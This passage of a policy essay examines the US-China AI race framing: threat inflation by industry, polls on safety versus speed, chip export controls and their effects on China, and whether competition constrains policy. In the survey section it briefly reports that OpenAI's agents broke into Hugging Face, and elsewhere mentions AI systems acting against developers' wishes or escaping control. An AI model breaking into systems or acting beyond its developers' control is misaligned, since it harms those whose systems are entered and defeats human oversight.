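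His evidence on innovation is the weaker of the two, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. An emissions standard may lead a carmaker to build a better car, but a six-month wait for safety tests may only delay an AI company. The shrinking gap supports both sides, because short leads make coming second matter less but also make a short delay more likely to put America second.

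### A lower standard of proof for threats

In a 2009 chapter on "hawkish biases", which Abiri cites, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that several common errors of judgment push leaders towards confrontation. One is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of an offer because an adversary made it. In an experiment Kahneman and Renshon have described, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan from their own government lower when they thought the Palestinians had written it. Kim's survey experiment, in which Americans took hostile acts at face value but doubted friendly ones, is also consistent with their argument.

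Small differences in how readily an analyst believes alarming and reassuring reports soon add up. Suppose she starts at even odds on whether China is racing and gets ten equally reliable reports. Five should each double the odds that it is, and five should each halve them. If she weighs them all fairly, they cancel out and she stays at 50 per cent. If she believes all five alarming reports but only two of the reassuring ones, she ends up at 89 per cent.

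If missing a real threat is worse than chasing a false one, as a defender of the double standard could argue, that is a good reason to act on a low probability but not to raise it. In the earlier example, the official already accounts for how bad a Chinese victory would be by setting its harm at 0.5, so he would count that harm twice if he also raised the probability of a Chinese victory to be safe.

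Some people in Washington treat Chinese interest in AI safety as a trick. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded, responded that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were walking right into it, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Such propaganda may well exist, but if every warning about AI from a Chinese scientist counts as manipulation, nothing a Chinese scientist says could be evidence of restraint.

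People can also underestimate a rival, as the surprise at DeepSeek showed. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had warned about Chinese AI for years, put the American lead at two or three years. DeepSeek released R1 the following January, four months after OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek's app soon topped the American download charts, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. An official who relied on Schmidt's estimate would have thought a six-month delay for safety testing posed almost no threat to the American lead, so complacency about China would also have distorted the official's view of the risk.

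The surprise then led to a new overstatement. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung" American companies. Arbel and Tokson describe the order as imposing basic safety reporting requirements, and it was in force when OpenAI released o1 ahead of everyone else. R1 was good evidence that Chinese companies were close behind, but not that reporting rules had let them catch up.

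### Who supplies the alarm

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) gives a well-known account of why it happens, based on great powers such as Germany and Japan that expanded until they ruined themselves. Snyder, a political scientist, argues that a few groups, such as armed services and arms makers, gained a great deal from expansion, while the burden was spread thinly across everyone else. These groups therefore had more reason to organise, and they often knew more about foreign threats than anyone who might contradict them. They backed one another's projects, so the state took on all of them at once, and they told the public that the whole package was necessary for security. Some leaders came to believe their own propaganda. The US Air Force fits this pattern, since it gave the highest estimates in the missile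 gap and would operate most of the new missiles.

AI companies are in a similar position. They gain from contracts and light regulation, they know more about their newest systems than officials do, and any catastrophe would mostly harm other people. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 working paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the industry has used the China argument to get what it wants. Lu's article in Transformer, largely based on the paper, follows the argument from 2017 through advertisements, testimony, lobbying and contracts.

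In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Stanford's figures for 2024 put American private AI investment at twelve times China's, though Wang may have been counting government money. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". When the administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan that year, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than thirty times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright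 rules for training data.

A collection of public statements can show that companies use the argument and profit when it succeeds, but not that it changed a particular decision. Lu also grants that some people who make the argument sincerely believe it.

The campaign against California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to measure the effect of arguing that regulation would help China. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the main reason he gave was that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a milder law that makes large developers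 publish their safety plans. Opponents had also warned that SB 1047 would harm start-ups and open-source software, so the China argument may not have been what made the campaign succeed.

Altman's reported claim about a Chinese AGI project is the clearest example of an interested party raising the alarm. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which summarises a New Yorker report, he began telling American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials pressed him for a source, he said only that he had heard things. One official looked into the claim and concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of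 such a programme.

This account became public almost nine years later and depends on what officials remembered. Futurism takes the official to mean that Altman made the story up, but someone can believe a rumour and still use it as a sales pitch. The officials asked for evidence and looked for it themselves, as Snyder would have wanted, but a state legislator who hears the same claim from a lobbyist has no intelligence agency to check it.

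None of this shows that the companies are wrong about China, since people can profit from a true belief. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He could have done so simply because he believed what he had written. But self-interest does make testimony less informative. If Altman would have reported a Chinese project whether or not there was one, his report should not change anyone's estimate of how likely the project is, and officials need other evidence.

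Critics of the race have interests too. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at one of China's leading universities, warns that the race narrative makes speed the priority and leaves blind spots in managing risk. Readers may want to treat that warning with care, because Beijing benefits if Americans think China isn't racing. Abiri teaches at a Peking University law school. Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded two research organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's policy on China. The way to deal with these interests is to check each argument, as with OpenAI's.

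Companies that agree about the rivalry can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Amodei warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and asked for tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) describes how the Trump administration angered national security experts in Washington in 2025 by letting Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China. This disagreement is healthier than the alliances in Snyder's account, because companies with opposed interests expose the weaknesses in each other's arguments. But both companies were arguing about how to beat China, and neither had much to gain from asking whether there was a race at all.

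### Security work and the neglected questions

The framing has also brought money and attention to some real dangers. Fortune (2024) reported that Marc Andreessen, whose firm paid for the campaign against SB 1047, was worried that American AI companies had weak security and that China could spy on them as the Soviets had spied on Los Alamos. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes a year of work, including interviews with more than a hundred specialists, on how to secure a national project to build superintelligence. The AI Action Plan emphasizes winning, but it also assigns DARPA to lead research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

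This is a strong reply to anyone who says that rivalry and safety are simply opposed. The same security measures would stop both a Chinese spy and a terrorist from stealing a model. But the two goals overlap only partly. Security against theft won't help if the model itself acts against its developers' wishes, and a government that hides its most advanced systems from foreign spies also hides them from outside researchers who might notice a fault. The research on control helps with loss of control whatever China does, so officials could have justified it without mentioning China.

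Another objection concerns issues that have little to do with security or catastrophe. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, argues that industry and national security figures use the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win state support for AI. It also calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything seems to justify any harm or expense. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who played down the climate harm from data centres by arguing that people would not organise themselves to solve climate change anyway, and that AGI had a better chance of solving it.

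AI Now makes the same complaint about people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. It thinks their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, which strengthens the demand to keep those systems from China. Critics of the race therefore disagree about which question the race distracts from. Rendall and colleagues think it is loss of control, while AI Now thinks it is the effect of existing products on workers, consumers and the climate.

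*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (2025), He and Heeks's review of academic and policy literature, finds that talk of a cold war is largely driven by "securitisation", the process by which officials and commentators come to treat a subject as a matter of national security. Securitisation could explain the crowding out, since national security officials have little reason to think about copyright or market power. Experts from a Cambridge University project also argued that the race framing obscures political and economic questions, in essays covered by Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

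These are arguments and literature reviews, and crowding out is hard to measure because nobody can count the laws that politicians never proposed. At least one vote suggests that the China argument has limits. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the leader of one trade association called important in the race against China. Supporters of the ban ran advertisements warning against letting China get the upper hand, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The vote is a counterexample to what Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described to Lu as an "open secret" in Washington, that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Trump later pursued much the same aim as the ban by executive order.

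### What surveys and experiments have found

If the rivalry framing distorts how people see risk, the effect should be measurable. Researchers could randomly divide people into two groups, describe AI to one group as a race with China and to the other without mentioning a race, and ask both how dangerous they think AI is. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

The closest study is a 2018 survey experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from what is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). All the American respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second said the arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen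 Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. All respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

The article about staying ahead made little difference. The article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but the one quoting Hawking had no clear effect, so the reduction may be partly due to the messenger or to chance. The experiment can't show the effect of the race framing, because even the people given no article had already read that a race was beginning. It also measured support for policies, not beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies, and agreement with one was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the other.

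America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, did find that support for developing AI as fast as possible rose by 14 points, though only to 33 per cent, after respondents considered the possibility of China leading. But it asked the same people before and after, with no comparison group, and people who hear one argument and then the same question again may guess which answer is expected.

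In ordinary polls, mentioning China doesn't produce a majority for speed. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to keep America ahead in technology, so the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's wish for regulation. In a Fox News poll that December, the option to go fast gave staying ahead of countries like China as a reason (Balara, 2025). Eight in ten voters still favoured care, and about two in ten favoured speed. The greater support for speed could reflect the mention of China, or a question that left fewer people undecided.

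In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* put the choice more directly, asking voters whether they would want stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. A majority said yes. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that, after reading the counterargument, likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. The institute campaigns for such standards and wrote the questions, so that margin deserves some caution.

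Americans hold these views although many think China is ahead. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36 per cent said China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent said the United States was, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*. Many also worry about the rivalry. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. People who knew more about AI were no more or less worried, so RAND attributes the concern to general views of China. Most Americans seem to want both AI leadership and safety rules, and to feel no need to choose between them unless a survey question forces them to.

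Focus groups give some idea of how people think about AI risk and rivalry together. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to messages about AI risk. Some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. But most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so their worry was about one-sided restraint.

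In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives that AI could be catastrophic. In the second, a plain account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face had a sizeable effect on the participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the break-in. The groups were small, and Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules. The story that worked best was true, but the search for the most persuasive one is a reminder that people who warn about AI can inflate threats too.

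Framing can change views on AI regulation in other contexts. In a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that messages about AI's environmental benefits reduced support for regulating it (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country experiment in which people chose between imaginary sets of rules. Those who thought AI was riskier more strongly preferred safety to innovation. The race framing could therefore change which rules people want if it changes how risky they think AI is, but neither experiment tested this. In a pilot with only 42 participants, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, reading about an AI-driven conflict made people think cooperation between the US and China was five to seven points more likely, but with so few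 people that difference could easily be chance.

A better experiment would ask participants separately how likely a catastrophe is and how large a chance of one would be acceptable. Hearing that China is six months behind should not change anyone's estimate of how likely a given AI system is to escape control. If it does, the framing has distorted their judgment of the danger. But the news may reasonably change how much danger they will accept, as it does in the calculation with 15 and 2.5 points. Ideally the participants would be officials and legislators, since they make the decisions and public opinion seems fairly resistant to the argument.

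## Do policies built on a predicted race change what the rival does?

A government that predicts a race can help cause one. Suppose the United States and China are in an assurance game, and each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Both estimates start at 60 per cent, so both plan to hold back. A mistaken intelligence report then lowers the United States' estimate to 45 per cent, and it starts to race. China notices, lowers its own estimate to 20 per cent and starts racing too. American officials will now think the report was right, because China is racing.

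In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that helps bring about what it predicts. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a false rumour that it is insolvent and all withdraw their money. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about the risks of both describing AI development as a race and actually racing, including careless safety work and a greater chance of conflict. They also accepted that the description partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

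Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explains how American AI companies' warnings could affect China. The companies address these warnings to officials in Washington, but Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders came to believe that any country that fell behind in AI would be permanently subject to foreign powers, they would have reason to catch up by any means. If they couldn't catch up, they might try to stop everyone, for instance by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Werner thinks AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage, but she objects to the companies' warnings because they make the rival more determined.

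A prediction that a rival will race is self-fulfilling only if the rival would otherwise have done something else. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race whatever America did, so the prediction would be true but not self-fulfilling. Critics of American policy therefore have to show that China sped up after Washington acted and give a reason to think it would have gone more slowly otherwise.

### Provoking a rival or deterring it

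Pressure frightens some rivals into arming and persuades others to back down. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell each other's offensive preparations from defensive ones. If attack is easier and the preparations look alike, even two peaceful states may frighten each other into an arms race. If defence is easier and the preparations look different, a state can protect itself without alarming a peaceful neighbour and can safely be firm with a neighbour that buys offensive weapons.

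It is hard to tell whether a rival is developing AI for civilian or military use, because the same cluster of chips can train a model for hospitals or for missile guidance. Xiao adds in *Beyond the AI Race* that people may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and that talk of a race encourages policymakers to see even precautions as hostile.

Specialists disagree about whether advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would favour whoever struck first. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could, but the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that governments might be quick to attack in a crisis even if those fears were unfounded.

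Firmness also works better when the rival can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour. It worked for China in October 2025, when Beijing announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend a new rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its own controls.

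American chip controls apply to China whether it races to AGI or develops AI slowly and carefully, so they give it no reason to choose the slower path. They are meant to slow a country that may race anyway, and they can do that even if they make it angrier. Suppose China's progress in AI is proportional to its computing power multiplied by its effort. If controls cut its computing power by 40 per cent, its effort must rise by two-thirds to restore its earlier rate of progress. But some of that effort will go into chip factories, which will later increase its computing power, so the controls may work over five years but not over fifteen.

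### Two American predictions

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machinery to make them. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. According to Transformer, key officials became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared that November. The dominance doctrine became popular in Washington, along with the belief that AGI was near. Denying China the chips made sense if it could not replace them before AGI arrived. The administration tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024.

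David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, predicted the opposite. He expected China to build its own chips if America cut it off, but to keep using American ones if it could buy them. Jensen Huang, who then headed Nvidia and had an obvious interest in agreeing, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

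In December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. At about the same time, the Justice Department said it had broken up a ring smuggling Nvidia chips, including H200s, to China. A US attorney quoted in TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025) said that whichever country controlled these chips would control AI technology. The licensing rule of January 2026 limited Nvidia's shipments to China to half the number of chips it shipped to American customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where independent laboratories would test them and the government would collect a 25 per cent tariff. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said these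 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

The two camps disagreed about timing as well as about China. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". If AGI is three years away, the number of chips China has now matters most, but if it is twenty years away, who will be making China's chips in 2040 matters more. Chip policy is fragile in this respect, because an official could reverse his position after a modest change in his AGI forecast, without changing his view of Beijing.

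### What denial achieved

A 2024 New York Times investigation, published in Deccan Herald as *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, found that the controls had made it harder and more expensive for China to develop AI. Two years later the chips were still scarce. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that in late October a Chinese seller quoted roughly three times the price of a year earlier for a server with eight H200s. This was only an asking price, but it fits the DeepSeek founder's earlier statement that chips were his company's main problem.

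The effect of export controls on Chinese models is harder to measure. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) says Chinese developers adapted by making up for weaker hardware with more efficient models and software. Abiri goes further, arguing that controls have done little to preserve a durable lead. But the H800 was legal to export until Washington banned it in October 2023, so DeepSeek's success under the loose first rules doesn't show that strict ones must fail.

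Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that controls held back innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. We would expect this of companies that had lost a supplier or a customer and needed new products, and it doesn't show that the new products were as good.

Chinese companies also got around the controls. The New York Times found a market in smuggled chips, including one shipment worth $103 million. Other Chinese companies legally rented American chips in foreign data centres. One supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and provided computing power to Chinese customers.

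On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for American companies there. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, though Nvidia expected no effect because it had other buyers waiting. If Jefferies is even roughly right, Chinese customers were still using a great many American chips four years after the first ban, so strict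 denial has barely been tried.

### What selling achieved

Few of the chips that Trump agreed to sell reached China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, although Washington had licensed more buyers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while an estimated 600,000 were still in Hong Kong pending permission to enter.

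The estimate of 600,000 chips may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, or $4,000 per chip. A Chinese university's tender that month priced H200s at roughly fifteen times as much. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters. On 17 November it told investors that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that China had already been refusing most deliveries.

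Sacks may have correctly predicted what Chinese companies would do if they could buy American chips, since server prices suggest that they wanted more H200s than they could get. But the decision was up to the Chinese government, which wanted them to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

Sacks's supporters can reply that it would have been rash for Beijing to depend on the offer, which came after three years of denial and with a cap, a tariff and licences that Washington could revoke. If America had kept selling from 2022, China might have stayed dependent, though nobody can now test this. The events of November gave Beijing further reason for caution, because within a year of Trump's decision Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 and Washington had restricted the rental of better chips.

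### What the controls added

China's leaders wanted their own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. The $47.5 billion fund they announced in May 2024 was, as Werner notes, the third round of state investment in a decade. The first fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second about 204 billion in 2019, and the third 344 billion. The second was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third 69 per cent larger than the second. State investment was therefore already growing and grew somewhat faster after the controls, although three funds are too few to establish a trend.

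American pressure began before the 2022 controls. Washington briefly cut off the Chinese manufacturer ZTE from American suppliers in 2018 and began restricting sales to Huawei in 2019, so only the first of the three funds came before these measures. The 2014 fund shows that the Biden controls didn't create the ambition, but American pressure may still have contributed to what followed.

The controls' main effect was probably to give Chinese chipmakers customers. While companies such as Alibaba could buy Nvidia's best products, they had little commercial reason to put up with Huawei's. Once they couldn't, Huawei gained buyers, income and engineers who would report faults in its software. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He wanted the controls lifted, so his figures deserve some caution. By August 2026, according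 to James, Chinese chips were coming to dominate the market.

Market share can rise even when output is small, if a better product is unavailable. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If the estimate for Hong Kong is right, three times that number of more powerful chips were waiting there in November 2026. Huawei has probably increased its output since, but the price of H200 servers suggests Chinese production had not ended the shortage. Both American camps were partly right, because denial kept China short of chips and also helped build the Chinese industry that may one day end the shortage.

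The state's response became better organised as well. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* (New York Times, November 2026) that Xi set up a secretive Party commission for science and technology in 2023, a few months after the first controls, and that it now coordinates the effort to overcome them. Officials from several governments told them that Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, had created a team that helps Chinese companies obtain and smuggle advanced chips and gathers intelligence on the industry. Chen has written publicly of a "struggle against blockades".

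The officials who described the team were anonymous, and some work for governments with an interest in tighter controls. China calls related allegations of spying on Huang "pure fabrication". If the report is accurate, the ministry's campaign has been running for at least two years, which would fit a response to the controls. But Chinese spies had pursued foreign technology for decades, so the controls probably gave an existing organisation a new, urgent task. American hawks and critics can both cite the smuggling as proof, either that China will stop at nothing to win or that the controls provoked it. Evidence that the ministry had made AI chips a priority before October 2022 would support the hawks' view, but the report contains none.

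The controls may also have made China harder to observe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners had reason to disclose less about their machines to avoid American scrutiny, especially if they were using smuggled chips. The paper's data on China didn't become noticeably less complete, but they covered only 10 to 20 per cent of Chinese computing power to begin with. If secrecy increases, American officials will have less evidence to correct a mistaken prediction.

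The contest over chips reinforces itself. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay for the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná describes a cycle in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then strengthen the case in Washington for more restrictions. This can escalate even if neither side wants it to. Beijing has an interest in saying that Washington moved first, but Werner describes the same cycle in an American magazine.

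American officials predicted a race because they feared that China was in a hurry to reach AGI, but China's limits on H200 imports suggest otherwise. The Biden team's prediction has therefore not been self-fulfilling so far, although Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that it still could be. If Chinese factories eventually produce enough good chips, Beijing will be able to start such a race more easily than it could have in 2022, and Washington will have lost its best means of slowing China down.

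### How Beijing reads Washington

Chinese officials also predict what their rival intends, and can make the same mistakes. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to CBS News. Beijing's suspicion that a slowdown was an American bid for dominance was plausible, because Amodei wanted one that preserved the democracies' lead, which would keep China behind.

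But Amodei runs a company, and Trump, who runs the government, rejected the idea on the same day that the ministry replied. Trump thought a slowdown would serve China, while Beijing thought it would serve America. They can't both be right about who would gain, though each had reason to fear a slowdown that only its own side followed. Beijing wasn't indifferent to the danger, since Xi had warned of "loss of control" in June and said in July that AI must always remain under human control.

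Beijing was more united in its response to the November chip rule. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* notes that the truce on rare earths was due to expire on 10 January 2027, which would let China repeat the threat that had worked in 2025.

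Some Chinese experts do distinguish between American hostility and disorganization. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University said that Washington had issued the rule hastily, under domestic political pressure and amid a power struggle between departments. There is evidence for this. Huang had resigned days earlier over an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials accuse of spying for China. A leading senator was accusing the Commerce Department of being lax, and the department wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

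Chen Hong still described the wider policy as one of containment, and his explanation may not reassure Beijing much. If a scandal at one company can change American policy, Beijing can't rely on a friendly decision such as the H200 licence either. It would have a reason to build its own chips even if it thought Trump wished China well.

American talk of a race may also weaken the people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening statement, that America was in a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. A Chinese official who proposes a delay for safety tests must answer colleagues who say that America will use the time to get ahead, just as members of Congress who want safety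 rules must answer Johnson.

Transformer reports this as a single remark by an unnamed person. Chinese warnings about loss of control also grew stronger over the following year, in Li Qiang's speeches and in *Qiushi*, while American leaders kept talking about winning. So the language may have made the advocates' work harder, but it didn't silence them.

### What simulation games can add

Players can act out an AI race many times, whereas nobody can rerun the years since 2022 without export controls. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and companies while AI advances. It reports that races were destabilising, that cybersecurity and unexpected crises often changed the course of a game, and that players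 repeatedly made international agreements, which then came under strain. Katzke and Futerman cite the study in arguing that a state that had fallen behind might well feel justified in attacking the leader's project, unless a treaty already protected the lagging state's independence.

These sessions can reveal problems that a planner might overlook, such as an agreement with no provision for a cyberattack, but they can't show how often such problems would occur. The evidence is what facilitators noticed. The games' designers also decide in advance how dangerous AI is and how much a lead is worth, which are the points that the two sides of the argument about racing dispute. A player who represents Beijing is also acting on a personal guess about what Beijing would do.

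A better test of the self-fulfilling prophecy would need a control group. Organisers could tell a random half of the American teams that China was racing, tell the other half that China's aims were unclear, and give every Chinese team the same instructions. If the Chinese teams raced more often against the Americans who had been told China was racing, the prediction would have changed the Chinese teams' behaviour, at least in a game.

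## Is competition a constraint whatever the rival intends?

Even if Beijing has no plan to reach AGI first, the United States may have good reason not to hold back. Chinese companies improve their models to win customers, so if American companies stopped for long enough, Chinese ones would overtake them even if nobody in Beijing had decided they should. This argument doesn't depend on what Xi Jinping wants. On this view, competition limits what any government can do without falling behind, and much the same would be true if the rival were friendlier.

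### The case for a constraint

America can stay ahead through a short or mild slowdown, but not through a long and deep one. If it leads by L months and its companies slow to a fraction s of their usual pace while Chinese companies keep to theirs, China catches up after L/(1 − s) months. With a seven-month lead, China catches up in seven months if American companies stop completely, 14 if they work at half speed and 35 if they work at 80 per cent.

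A country that gives up its lead can't quickly get it back. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced an advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began production there only in late 2024. If America gave up its lead because China's aims looked modest, and those aims then changed, America might need years to catch up.

Competition also affects which rules survive. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Whatever President Kennedy thought of Soviet motives, he would have struggled to explain to Congress why only America should abstain. A chief executive whose customers can leave for a competitor is in a similar position. On this view, a rule that ignores competition either never passes or is abandoned as soon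 as a rival causes alarm.

The political claim is the least certain of these. Most American voters tell pollsters that they want stricter AI rules even if the rules shrink the country's lead, so leaders may be wrong to fear that voters would punish them for adopting such rules. But voters might answer differently after a Chinese breakthrough. A country can also keep its rules regardless of what a rival does when falling behind would do little harm, as the United States did after Nixon renounced biological weapons, so the argument depends on how much a lead in AI matters.

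### How close is China?

Measurements of the gap differ, largely because they compare different things. The figures below come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute; from CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI; from two comparisons by the research group Epoch AI; and from Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*.

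| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | One Chinese model with American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, on a general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models from any country, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
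| Stanford HAI | The top American with the top Chinese model, on users' votes | 2.7 per cent |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed one controls access to it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so writers often treat the lag of open models behind closed ones as China's lag behind the United States. The two lags can differ, because Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed and OpenAI has released an open-weight one.

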